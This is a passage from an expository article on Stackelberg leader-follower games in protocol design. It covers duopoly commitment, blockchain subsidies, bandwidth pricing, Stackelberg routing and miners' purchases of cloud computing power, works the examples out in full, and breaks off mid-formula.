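# Stackelberg games in protocol design: setting rules and prices before users and miners respond

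## Leader-follower games and how they are solved

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other players, the followers, observe it and then do what is best for themselves. Economists devised the model for firms competing in a market, but it suits any setting in which someone fixes a price or a rule before others respond. For example, a government sets a road toll, and drivers then choose their routes.

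Protocol design has the same leader-follower structure. A protocol is a set of rules that the computers in a network follow. Its designer decides things such as what users pay, what machine operators earn and how much traffic the network accepts. Users and operators then act in their own interest, so a fee that seemed sensible can drive away the wrong people or attract far too much traffic. The designer therefore has to work out how they will react before choosing the rules, and game theory has a standard method for doing that.

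### Von Stackelberg's duopoly

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the model in 1934, in a book first translated into English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how many units to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the market price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, that profit is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Similarly, firm 2's profit is highest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2 for any given q₁.

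If the firms choose at the same time, each must produce its most profitable quantity given the other's. That means q = (12 − q)/2, so each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838.

Now let firm 1 move first, in full view of firm 2. Whatever q₁ turns out to be, firm 2 will answer with (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 knows this, so its profit depends on its own output alone:

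q₁(12 − q₁ − (12 − q₁)/2) = q₁(12 − q₁)/2

The leader's profit is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) give the general version: with price T − Q and a cost of c per unit, the leader produces (T − c)/2 and the follower (T − c)/4.

The leader earns extra profit because the follower produces less when the leader produces more. When both firms choose at once, one more unit from firm 1 lowers the price by a full unit. When firm 1 leads, the same unit also makes firm 2 cut back by half a unit, so the price falls by only half a unit.

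| Case | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 leads | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 1 revises after firm 2 has settled on 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| Both act as leaders | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the leader must be unable to change its mind

Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would do best to cut its output from 6 to 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. But if firm 1 is free to make that cut, firm 2 will anticipate it and make 3.75 instead of 3. Firm 1 would then prefer 4.125, and so on until both firms make 4. Firm 1 earns 16 at that point, compared with 18 if it commits to 6 in advance.

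Some algorithms for Stackelberg games let the players take turns, each adjusting to the other's latest choice. Koirala and Laine (2023), in *Monte Carlo Optimization for Solving Multilevel Stackelberg Games*, point out that these methods do not converge to the Stackelberg solution, because they leave the followers' reactions out of the leader's calculation. A designer does roughly the same thing by repeatedly adjusting a fee to suit last month's traffic without considering how users will react to the next fee.

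In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) explains that commitment requires a leader who cannot backtrack and a follower who sees the commitment before moving. He illustrates this with a small game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

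Up earns the row player one more than Down in either column, so the column player expects Up and picks Left, and both get 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player switches to Right and the row player gets 2. Announcing Down without a binding commitment doesn't work, because the column player knows the row player would still gain by switching to Up. The row player does even better if it can commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities. With a 51 percent chance of Down and a 49 percent chance of Up, Right is still the column player's better choice, and the row player gets 2.49 on average.

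Real commitments are often partial. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) model a leader that first commits to a set of actions, then picks one from that set at the same time as the follower acts. The model reduces to von Stackelberg's game if every available set contains a single action, and to Cournot's if the only available set contains all the leader's actions. When the sets divide the leader's range of actions into intervals, the leader earns at least its lowest Cournot payoff and at most its Stackelberg payoff. With more irregular sets, it can earn less than if it could not commit at all.

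A partial promise also works if it rules out the change the leader will later want to make. In the duopoly above, a binding promise to make at least 6 units is as good as a promise to make exactly 6, because the leader is only tempted to make fewer. A promise to make at most 6 doesn't prevent this, so both firms end up making 4. A protocol designer can make a believable promise without restricting itself more than necessary by first working out which way it will later want to deviate.

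Von Stackelberg doubted that leadership would last. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote his view that the firm which gave way at first would eventually try again for dominance. If both firms insist on producing the leader's 6 units, the price falls to zero, as the last row of the first table shows. Protocols usually avoid this conflict because an ordinary user cannot publish rules for the whole network.

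### Best responses and equilibria

The reasoning so far used four concepts that deserve exact definitions. Let aᵢ be the action of player i, let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everybody else, and let uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be player i's payoff. A best response is an action that gives player i the highest payoff, given what the others do:

BRᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = arg max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here "arg max" means the action, or actions, at which the payoff is highest. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions in which every player is already at a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone:

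aᵢ ∈ BRᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every player i

Four units each is the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous duopoly. Six and three is not one, because firm 1 would rather make 4.5.

When players move in sequence, a strategy has to be a plan that covers every situation the player might face, including those that never arise. A plan can therefore include a bluff. Suppose firm 2 announces that it will make 4 units no matter what firm 1 does. If firm 1 believes this, its best output is also 4. Both firms earn 16 and neither gains by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. Yet firm 2 would not carry out its plan if firm 1 made 6, because it would earn 8 by making 4 units and 9 by making 3.

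Subgame perfect equilibrium rules such bluffs out. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some history of moves. A profile of strategies σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the part of σ that applies in any subgame is an equilibrium of that subgame:

σ restricted to g is a Nash equilibrium of g, for every subgame g

Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. In praising the translation of von Stackelberg's book, the economist Eric Maskin said that the 1934 model had anticipated Selten's concept.

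The usual way to find a subgame perfect equilibrium is backward induction, which starts with the last decision and finds the best choice in every situation where that decision could arise. It then treats those choices as known, solves the decision before, and continues back to the first. Each step produces a rule, such as (12 − q₁)/2. The player one step earlier needs the whole rule to compare the outcomes of all its options, including those it won't choose.

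For the Stackelberg equilibrium, write L(x, y) for the leader's payoff when the leader does x and the follower does y, and BR(x) for the follower's best responses to x. The pair (x₀, y₀) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if

y₀ ∈ BR(x₀), and L(x₀, y₀) ≥ L(x, y) for every x and every y ∈ BR(x)

Liu, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain*, give an equivalent definition in which the leader is a company that sells computing power and the follower is a buyer. In this definition, a follower who is indifferent between options takes the one the leader prefers. Conitzer notes that when the leader commits to a single action without randomizing, most game theorists would call the result the subgame perfect equilibrium of a different game, in which the leader moves first, rather than a new solution concept.

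A leader can always commit to the action it would have taken in a Nash equilibrium and expect the matching response. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs, so in this sense leading cannot hurt. Followers have no such guarantee, and firm 2's payoff fell from 16 to 9 when firm 1 led. How a protocol's users fare when the designer leads depends on what the designer maximizes, which much of the literature assumes is the welfare of everyone involved.

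### Blocks, fees and rewards

Researchers have applied these tools to several blockchain protocols. A blockchain is a record of transactions, and many computers each keep a copy of it. Users send their transactions to a waiting pool. A block producer picks some of them and packs them into a block, which also carries a digital fingerprint of the previous block. These fingerprints link the blocks into a chain. In a proof-of-work system, the block producers are miners, who compete to solve a computational puzzle for the right to add the next block. In a proof-of-stake system, they are validators, who earn a turn by locking up some of the network's own currency. Block producers earn transaction fees, which users attach to get their transactions included, and a block reward, which the protocol usually pays in newly created coins. In Bitcoin, users often set the fee per byte of data, so larger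 transactions cost more. Changing any of these rules requires an upgrade, in which developers publish new software and the operators of the network agree to run it. *An Incentive Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchain Storage* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2021) treats the online community that agrees on such changes as the protocol designer, and gives as an example a 2018 proposal from Ethereum's community to cut the block reward by 33 percent.

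The leader in a public blockchain is a loose group of people, and its commitment holds only as long as that group is unwilling to upgrade the protocol again.

### Three stages, one inside another

A blockchain has at least two kinds of follower, and one often reacts to the other. Liu, Fang and colleagues use a three-stage game in which the designer sets fees and taxes, users decide how many transactions to send, and miners decide which ones to include. Because there are many users and many miners, a Nash equilibrium among the players in each stage, given all earlier moves, replaces the single best response. *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games* (2014) sets this out for games with a single tier of followers.

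Let the designer choose x. In Stage II, players numbered i choose y₁, y₂ and so on, written together as y. In Stage III, players numbered j choose z₁, z₂ and so on, written together as z. The problem, solved from the last stage to the first, is then:

- Stage III: for each x and y, find z such that every zⱼ maximizes wⱼ(x, y, z), holding the other Stage III choices fixed. Call the result Z(x, y).
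- Stage II: for each x, find y such that every yᵢ maximizes vᵢ(x, y, Z(x, y)), holding the other Stage II choices fixed. Call the result Y(x).
- Stage I: choose x to maximize W(x, Y(x), Z(x, Y(x))).

Here w and v are the payoffs of the two groups of followers, and W is the designer's objective. A Stage II player takes the other Stage II players' choices as fixed, but knows that changing its own yᵢ will change the Stage III response Z(x, y). It therefore follows the designer and leads the Stage III players. Koirala and Laine write the same structure for any number of levels, with a single decision-maker at each, and mention several players per level as an extension.

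Problems like this are NP-hard in general, even with only two levels, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This is one reason models in the field so often assume straight-line demand curves and identical players. These assumptions let researchers write Y and Z as formulas, but they may not describe how people actually behave.

### A subsidy worked backwards

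In an invented example, a designer pays a subsidy of s coins for every transaction included in a block. The only block producer, whose cost is 2 coins per transaction, sees s and sets the price p that users pay. Users see p and send 10 − p transactions.

Stage III is already solved, since 10 − p is the users' response to any price. In Stage II the producer collects p from the user and s from the protocol, and so earns

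(p + s − 2)(10 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 12 − s − 2p = 0, so p = (12 − s)/2. Each extra coin of subsidy lowers the price by half a coin, and the producer keeps the other half. The number of transactions is 4 + s/2.

In Stage I the designer maximizes welfare, which is the total value of the transactions to their senders minus the cost of processing them. The subsidy is only a transfer of coins, so it cancels out of this total. A transaction is worth processing if its sender values it at 2 or more, so the designer wants a price of 2. Solving (12 − s)/2 = 2 gives s = 8. Without a subsidy, the price would be 6 and there would be 4 transactions. The subsidy raises the number of transactions to 8 and welfare from 24 to 32.

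A designer who skipped Stage II might try to lower the price from 6 to 2 by offering a subsidy of 4, expecting the producer to pass it on in full. The price would fall only to 4.

A drawback of this solution is that the designer pays out 64 coins to raise welfare by 8, while the producer's profit rises from 16 to 64. The payment is harmless only if raising the coins does no damage elsewhere in the network. If each coin of subsidy does a tenth of a coin's worth of damage, this small change in the leader's objective nearly halves the best subsidy, from 8 to about 4.6, even though everyone responds to any given subsidy as before.

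### When the designer has demand wrong

Now suppose that the designer has committed to s = 8 but users actually send only 8 − p transactions. The producer, who knows the true demand, maximizes (p + 6)(8 − p) and sets a price of 1, which is below the processing cost of 2 coins. Users send 7 transactions instead of the optimal 6, and the seventh is worth less to its sender than it costs to process. A designer who knew the true demand would have chosen a subsidy of 6.

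The mistake lowers welfare only slightly, from 18 to 17.5, which is still well above the 13.5 that users and the producer would reach with no subsidy. With demand a − p and cost c, the best subsidy is a − c, and an error of e in the designer's estimate of a reduces welfare by e²/8, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The mistake has a larger effect on the designer's spending, which rises from 36 coins to 56.

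An error about who the followers are can be far worse. Suppose demand is again 10 − p, but the sole producer is replaced by several who undercut one another until none makes a profit. With s = 8, the price falls to 2 − 8 = −6, so producers pay users 6 coins to send a transaction. If the demand line continues to negative prices, users send 16 transactions, many of them junk sent to collect the payment, and welfare is 0. Under competition, the right subsidy would have been zero. The designer had the demand curve and the cost exactly right, so the loss comes entirely from assuming the wrong game in Stage II.

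### The relation to mechanism design

In the game above, the designer knows the followers' payoffs. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules without this knowledge, when players have private information such as what a transaction is worth to them or what it costs them to process one. The designer still commits to a rule before the players respond, but now has to judge each rule by its average result over everything the players might privately know. The designer can also choose any rule that ties payments and outcomes to what the players do or report, instead of choosing only a single number.

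A designer can gain a lot by choosing a whole rule instead of a fixed subsidy. Suppose the designer thinks demand is equally likely to be 10 − p or 8 − p. The best fixed subsidy is 7, which is slightly wrong in both cases. A rule that forbids prices above 2 does better. The producer charges 2 and just breaks even, and users send 8 or 6 transactions, which is the right number in each case. The designer doesn't need to estimate demand or pay a subsidy.

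The designer does need to know the producer's cost. If the true cost is 3, a ceiling of 2 shuts the producer down. But if the designer asks the producer for its cost and promises to set the ceiling there, then with demand 10 − p, a producer whose cost is 2 will answer 6, the price it would have charged without a ceiling. Much of mechanism design consists of finding incentive compatible rules, which are rules under which such a player does best by telling the truth.

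Blockchain papers use the word "mechanism" loosely, and many of the schemes they describe are Stackelberg games with a very well-informed leader. Liu, Fang and colleagues call their scheme a mechanism, and their designer charges two types of user different taxes. That appears to require the designer to tell the types apart, and a user who could pass for the type that pays less would have an incentive to do so.

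## Pricing and routing traffic in communication networks

Researchers studied leaders and followers in communication networks well before they applied the idea to blockchains. The leader is a network operator, and the followers are users who share a link, a connection that can carry only a limited amount of data per second, called its capacity or bandwidth. As traffic approaches capacity, data has to wait and the delay grows for everyone. Each sender bears only part of the delay it causes, and the rest, called an externality, falls on others. The operator can respond by charging for traffic or by routing some of it itself.

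### A price for bandwidth

Başar and Srikant (2002), in *A Stackelberg Network Game with a Large Number of Followers*, model a provider that sets a price per unit of bandwidth to maximize its revenue. Their network has several links in a row, and some users cross all of them while others cross only one. The reasoning is easier to follow on a single link with n identical users. Let the link's capacity be nc, so that c is the capacity per user. If user j sends xⱼ and total traffic is X, the user's payoff is

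w log(1 + xⱼ) − pxⱼ − 1/(nc − X)

The first term is the benefit of sending data, where w measures how much the user values it and the logarithm makes each additional unit worth less than the one before. The second term is the payment to the provider. The third is the loss from congestion, which equals the average delay in a standard queueing model and grows without limit as traffic nears capacity. The same kind of queue can also model transactions waiting for a block.

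Backward induction starts with the users. User j takes everyone else's traffic as given and sends more until the benefit of a little extra traffic equals its cost:

w/(1 + xⱼ) = p + 1/(nc − X)²

The right-hand side is the same for everybody, so all users send the same amount x, and X = nx. Rearranging gives

p = w/(1 + x) − 1/(n²(c − x)²)

This expression falls as x rises, so each price leads to exactly one level of traffic. If the price reaches w − 1/(nc)², nobody sends anything.

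Başar and Srikant prove that the equilibrium is unique in the whole network by changing the payoffs in a way that leaves behaviour alone. A user's choice doesn't depend on terms it cannot influence, so they add the other users' benefits and payments to each user's payoff. Everyone then has the same objective, which on a single link is

w log(1 + x₁) + … + w log(1 + xₙ) − pX − 1/(nc − X)

The Nash equilibrium is at this function's single peak. The function includes the congestion cost only once, although all n users bear it, so users send too much traffic if the price is zero.

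The provider can now choose x and let the earlier formula supply the price. Its revenue per user is

px = wx/(1 + x) − x/(n²(c − x)²)

and setting the derivative to zero gives

w/(1 + x)² = (c + x)/(n²(c − x)³)

This is a cubic equation with a simple solution when c = 1. If k is the cube root of n²w, then

x = (k − 1)/(k + 1) and p = w(k + 1)/(2k) − (k + 1)²/(4n²)

The next table uses these formulas with w = 8. Capacity grows with the number of users, at one unit each.

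| Users | Price | Traffic per user | Congestion cost per user | Revenue per user | Payoff per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.18 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 3.25 | 0.79 |
| 125 | 4.04 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 3.88 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 3.97 | 1.43 |

The larger link has less delay even though a larger fraction of its capacity is in use. Delay depends on total spare capacity, which rises from about 1.8 units to 10 even as each user's share of it shrinks. For other values of c, the price approaches w/(c + 1) as the number of users grows, falling towards that limit if c is above 1/2 and rising towards it if c is below 1/2. In both cases, the congestion cost shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3). Başar and Srikant write that each user's net utility also falls, but it rises under their own formula, as in the table.

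Revenue per unit of bandwidth also rises towards w/(c + 1), which is 4 in the example. If a unit of bandwidth costs less than that, the provider profits from taking on more users and adding capacity in proportion. Başar and Srikant had reached the same conclusion for a single link in *Revenue-maximizing pricing and capacity expansion in a many-users regime* (2002).

The provider may still build too little capacity per user. With many users, it earns nearly wc/(c + 1) from each, so a small increase in capacity per user earns it only about w/(c + 1)² per unit added, or 2 when c = 1. Suppose bandwidth costs 3 per unit. Adding users and capacity together, with c fixed at 1, is profitable, but the provider would earn more by building only about 0.63 units per user. The benefit to users would justify about 1.67.

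The provider's price can be too high or too low for users. With 8 users, the provider charges 4.18, but the price that maximizes users' total benefit minus their congestion costs is 3.82. With 1,000 users, the provider charges 4.01, slightly below the best price of 4.03. Each user considers how its own traffic changes the delay when deciding how much to send, but this effect is tiny on a link with 1,000 users. Delay therefore barely reduces the provider's sales, and the provider lets the link get too crowded.

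To set its price, the provider has to know the number of users, the capacity, the form of the payoffs and the value of w. If users differ, it needs only the average w, as long as all of them send something. But an error in that average can leave the link unused or congested. A provider with 1,000 users who believes that w is 8 charges 4.01. If w is actually 4, nobody sends anything, because even the first bit of traffic is worth less than the price. If w is 16, users crowd onto the link and the congestion cost is about 2, compared with 0.13 at the right price.

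### Routing part of the traffic

An operator that cannot charge users may still control where some of the traffic goes. In a simple example, two links connect the same two points. The delay on one link equals x, the amount of traffic on it, and the delay on the other is always 1. One unit of traffic comes from a very large number of tiny users, each of whom picks the faster link. They settle at a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no user could find a faster route.

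The variable link is never slower than the constant one, so everyone takes it and the total delay is 1. If only x units took it, the total would be

x² + (1 − x)

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Selfish users don't stay there, because those on the constant link wait twice as long as the others and would switch.

Now let a leader control a share α of the traffic, up to half, and commit to sending it over the constant link. The followers all take the variable link, and the total delay is

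(1 − α)² + α = 1 − α + α²

A leader with a quarter of the traffic brings the total down to 13/16, and one with half reaches the optimum of 3/4.

Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997), in *Achieving Network Optima Using Stackelberg Routing Strategies*, studied a network manager who routes part of the traffic before users route the rest. In their network, parallel links join the same two points, and each user is large enough to split its own traffic among them. They derived conditions under which the manager can bring the whole network to its optimum by controlling only that part of the traffic.

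The share of traffic the leader needs to control depends on the links. Suppose the delay on the variable link is 2x instead of x. Without a leader, half the traffic takes each link and everyone has a delay of 1. A leader who controls half the traffic and sends it all over the constant link doesn't reduce the total delay, because the followers still fill the variable link up to 1/2. The optimum puts only 1/4 of the traffic on the variable link, for a total delay of 7/8, and the leader must control three quarters of the traffic to reach it.

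Roughgarden (2004), in *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*, asked what a leader controlling a share α of the traffic can guarantee on any set of parallel links. In his strategy, the leader computes the optimal assignment of all the traffic, then fills links to their optimal amounts, starting with the slowest in that assignment, until its own traffic runs out. If the delay on each link is continuous and never falls as traffic rises, the total delay is at most 1/α times the optimum. If each delay is a straight-line function of traffic, the bound tightens to 4/(3 + α). For a leader with a quarter of the traffic, the two bounds are 4 and about 1.23. The actual ratio in the first two-link example is 13/12, or about 1.08. Roughgarden also proved that finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard, even with straight-line delays.

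The general bound cannot be improved. Suppose the variable link has no delay until its traffic is just short of 3/4, and its delay then rises steeply to 1 at 3/4. The optimal routing keeps the link's traffic just below the level where delay starts to rise, so the total delay is little more than 1/4. But a leader with a quarter of the traffic cannot stop the followers from filling the link, so all traffic has a delay of 1, and the total is about four times the optimum.

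The guarantee also requires the links to be parallel. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* gives a family of more complicated networks, each with a single origin and destination, in which no strategy provides a comparable guarantee.

Even on two parallel links, the leader has to accept worse service for its own traffic. At the optimum, the leader's half of the traffic waits 1 and the followers' half waits 1/2. A leader who cared only about its own traffic would move half of it to the variable link. That would cut the leader's total delay from 1/2 to 7/16 but raise the network's from 3/4 to 13/16. An internet provider acting as leader would have to send its own customers over the slow route.

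A leader can also use a toll, without controlling anyone's traffic. If using the variable link costs a toll t, measured in units of delay, users spread out until x + t = 1. The total delay is then 1 − t + t², the same as when a leader routes a share t itself. A toll of 1/2 minimizes it. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) uses an almost identical pair of links to show that the users' response can have kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. Here, traffic on the variable link falls steadily as the toll rises from 0 to 1, then stays at zero for higher tolls.

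### Learning how users respond

The routing leader has to know the delay function of every link and the total amount of traffic, and it has to be right that followers take the fastest route. A leader who lacks this kind of information can try something and watch what happens. In Başar and Srikant's model one trial is enough, since the provider can observe x at any price and calculate

w = (1 + x)(p + 1/(n²(c − x)²))

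The calculation works only if users really have logarithmic benefits. Recent research looks for methods that don't rely on such a formula.

*No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) considers a leader who sees only its own cost after each round. In the simulated example, an authority sets charging prices in two districts, and three ride-hailing companies decide where to send their electric cars. The authority's cost measures how far the outcome is from an even spread of cars. The authority fits a smooth statistical model to the costs it has seen so far, then tries the prices that could plausibly give the lowest cost.

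Setting prices in proportion to each district's potential revenue gave a cost of 0.22. Within 25 rounds, the first five of which used random prices, the algorithm found prices with a cost below 0.0001. The average cost over the rounds was much higher, at about 0.06. Maddux and colleagues prove that this average approaches the lowest achievable cost as the rounds continue. Their proof requires that the companies have a single equilibrium for each set of prices, that they settle close to it before the prices change again, and that similar prices lead to similar costs.

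A leader can learn faster by using what it already knows about its objective. A road authority can calculate its revenue from tolls and traffic, even if it cannot predict the traffic. Fischer and Paccagnan (2026), in *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders*, therefore estimate only the drivers' response. Their algorithm observes traffic at the current tolls and at two nearby sets of tolls, then adjusts all the tolls in the direction that should raise the authority's objective, revenue minus a penalty for high tolls. On 225 simulated road networks, it consistently outperformed a method that treats the whole objective as unknown.

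The simulations ran for 150 adjustments, and each adjustment requires traffic to settle three times. If traffic took a day to settle, the experiments would take 450 days. The convergence proof also guarantees only a point near which small changes appear to bring little improvement, and that point can be far from the best one. An authority trying to reduce delay on the two-link network could start with a toll of 1.5, see that small changes have no effect, and never discover that a toll of 1/2 would cut the total delay by a quarter.

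*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning can also fail when a leader meets a follower with randomly drawn payoffs in every round. If the leader starts with no knowledge of the possible payoffs and sees only what each follower does, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss, compared with the best fixed commitment, shrinks to zero. An algorithm can guarantee this if the leader also learns each follower's payoffs after the round. The result is compatible with the positive one of Maddux and colleagues, in which the leader faces the same companies every time and costs change smoothly with the price.

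Followers may also have a reason to mislead a leader who is learning. If a provider estimates w from this month's traffic, a user can send less now to get a lower price later. One of three large customers can shift the estimate much more than one user among 1,000 can. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) analyses a follower who knows the leader's learning rule and can distort what the leader observes, within a budget. It proves lower bounds on the leader's losses over a broad class of learning rules, and shows that a simple rule does about as well as those bounds allow if the follower is approximately rational. Manipulation does not always hurt the leader. In one of the paper's examples, it partly corrects an estimate that was already biased.

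## Selling computing power and block space to miners

Miners differ from the bandwidth customers of the previous section because extra computing power doesn't give them more to share. In a proof-of-work system, the protocol adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that blocks arrive at a steady rate, about one every ten minutes in Bitcoin. If every miner doubles its power, the rate of blocks and each miner's chance of winning stay the same. This affects both the firms that sell computing power to miners and the users who buy space in the miners' blocks.

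### The mining contest

Suppose n miners compete for a reward R, and computing power costs p per unit. If miner i buys qᵢ units and all miners together buy S, miner i wins with probability qᵢ/S. Its expected payoff is

R qᵢ/S − p qᵢ

An extra unit raises S as well as qᵢ, so it adds less to the share of a miner who already has a large one. Miner i buys until the last unit is worth exactly its price:

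R(S − qᵢ)/S² = p

This condition is the same for everybody, so all miners buy the same amount q, and S = nq. Substituting gives

q = R(n − 1)/(n²p), and total spending npq = R(n − 1)/n

Total spending does not depend on the price. With R = 8 and n = 4, each miner buys 1.5 units at a price of 1, and together they spend 6. At a price of 2, each buys 0.75 units, and together they again spend 6. Each miner's expected profit is 0.5 in both cases.

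If miners choose how much money to spend instead of how many units to buy, miner i's payoff is R mᵢ/M − mᵢ, where R is the reward, mᵢ is the miner's spending, and M is the total spending of all miners. The price doesn't appear in this payoff, so total spending doesn't depend on it. Demand therefore has an elasticity of −1, meaning that a small percentage rise in price cuts the quantity by the same percentage. A protocol designer can get more computing power to protect the network by raising R, since doubling the reward doubles the power that miners buy at a given price.

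Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. In *Bitcoin*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) apply it to miners with different costs. If miner i pays cᵢ per unit, the same condition gives it a share of 1 − cᵢS/R, or nothing if this is negative. The shares must add up to one, which determines S, and Arnosti and Weinberg prove that the resulting equilibrium is unique. With three miners whose costs are 2, 3 and 3, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A fourth miner with a cost of 4 or more would stay out.

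A small cost advantage therefore gives a miner a large share of all computing power. If a miner's costs are 20 percent below those of any active rival, its share must be at least 20 percent. Economies of scale concentrate mining further. For example, if the chance of winning is proportional to qᵢ raised to the power 1.1, at most 11 miners can be active, even if their costs are identical.

### A cloud provider sets the price

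Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Cloud/Fog Computing Resource Management and Pricing for Blockchain Networks*, turn the contest into a Stackelberg game. Their miners own phones and other small devices, and rent computing power from a cloud provider. The provider sets prices first, and N miners then decide how much to buy. If miner i buys xᵢ at a price pᵢ and total purchases are X, its payoff is

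(R + r tᵢ) e^(−λztᵢ) xᵢ/X − pᵢxᵢ

Here tᵢ is the number of transactions in the miner's block, which the model takes as given, and r is the fee from each. The exponential term is the chance that the rest of the network accepts the block. Larger blocks take longer to spread, so the network is more likely to accept a rival's block first. The rate at which miners find blocks is λ, and z is the delay that each transaction adds.

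The provider's profit is the sum of (pᵢ − cT)xᵢ over all miners. Supplying one unit costs cT, where c is the cost of electricity and T is the time needed to mine a block.

It helps to write aᵢ for (R + r tᵢ)e^(−λztᵢ), the amount miner i can expect to collect if it solves the puzzle first. Suppose the provider charges everyone the same price p. Each miner buys until aᵢ(X − xᵢ)/X² = p, and combining these N conditions gives

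X = (N − 1)/(pA), and xᵢ = X − pX²/aᵢ

where A = 1/a₁ + … + 1/a_N. These formulas hold if every miner buys something and none reaches the model's limits on individual purchases.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the miners' equilibrium is unique under the condition

2(N − 1)/aᵢ < A for every i

This condition can never hold with two or more miners. Adding the N inequalities gives 2(N − 1)A < NA, which requires N < 2. But the result doesn't need the condition. Dividing each miner's payoff by aᵢ turns the game into a contest for a reward of 1 in which miner i has a cost of p/aᵢ. By Arnosti and Weinberg's theorem, this contest has a unique equilibrium for any number of miners above one.

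A more serious difficulty arises in the provider's decision. Its revenue is pX = (N − 1)/A, which is the same at every price. Its profit is

(1 − cT/p)(N − 1)/A

Raising the price p brings in no extra revenue, but it lets the provider supply fewer units, so profit always rises with p. A best price exists only because the model caps the price. Xiong and colleagues show that the profit curve is strictly concave and conclude that there is a unique best price, but a strictly concave curve can rise without reaching a peak, and the derivative they calculate is positive at every price.

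They acknowledge this in their simulations, where the optimal uniform price always equals the cap of 100. They consider this useful because the provider can set the price without knowing much about the miners. But nothing in the model explains why the cap is 100 instead of 10 or 1,000, so the main output of the pricing problem is a number they chose themselves.

The choice matters far more to the blockchain than to the provider. In the simulations, 100 miners compete for a reward of about 14,000, so they spend about 13,800 in total whether the price is 10 or 100. Supplying a unit costs 0.6 if T is 600 seconds, the average time between blocks in the model. At that cost, raising the price from 10 to 100 increases the provider's profit by about 6 percent and cuts the network's computing power by 90 percent. An attacker with another source of computing power would then need only a tenth as much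 to match the miners.

In practice, the miners' alternatives could limit the price. If miners could run their own machines for 3 per unit, the provider could not charge more than 3. In a model that included this option, the cap would have an economic meaning, and the provider would need to know the miners' own costs to find it.

Xiong and colleagues also ran an experiment with phones and Ethereum mining software. They varied one miner's computing power, held the other miners' power fixed, and had the miners produce 1,000 blocks. The miner's share of the blocks closely matched its share of the power. This supports the model's winning probabilities, but the experiment did not involve prices, so it did not test how much power miners would buy.

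### Charging miners different prices

The provider can earn slightly more by setting an individual price for each miner. Miner i spends aᵢsᵢ(1 − sᵢ), where sᵢ is its share of the computing power. Adjusting the prices relative to one another changes these shares and can raise total spending.

One of the simulations has three miners, whose blocks contain 100, 200 and 300 transactions. The next table applies the formulas to this simulation's parameters, ignoring the small cost of supplying the computing power.

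| Transactions in block | Uniform price | Units bought | Individual price | Units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 21.5 | 81 | 31.7 |
| 200 | 100 | 31.5 | 90 | 34.5 |
| 300 | 100 | 39.0 | 100 | 36.6 |

The discounts go to the miners with the smallest prizes. These miners buy more, which makes the contest more even, and total spending rises from about 9,190 to 9,330. Demand changes in the same directions that Xiong and colleagues report. The gain is only 1.5 percent, and it depends on the provider knowing the size of each miner's block. The largest miner would also have a reason to buy its power through the smallest one.

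A price cap is still needed when the provider sets a separate price for each miner. Doubling every price halves every purchase, so the provider earns the same revenue while supplying less. It would again like to raise prices without limit, so at least one price must end up at the cap. Xiong and colleagues' proof wrongly places the optimum strictly inside the allowed range.

### Competing sellers and cooperating miners

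Competition between sellers doesn't make miners spend more. *Multi-Leader Multi-follower Stackelberg Game in Mobile Blockchain Mining*, by Jiang, Li and Wu, adds a second seller, an edge provider, whose computers are close to the miners. Blocks found in the distant cloud reach the network late and sometimes lose to a block found at the edge, so miners are willing to pay more for edge computing power.

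Let Pₑ be the edge price, P꜀ the cloud price, and β the chance that another miner finds a conflicting block during the cloud's delay. If N identical miners have enough money and the edge provider has enough capacity, and miners buy from both sellers, total purchases are

Edge: γβ/(Pₑ − P꜀)

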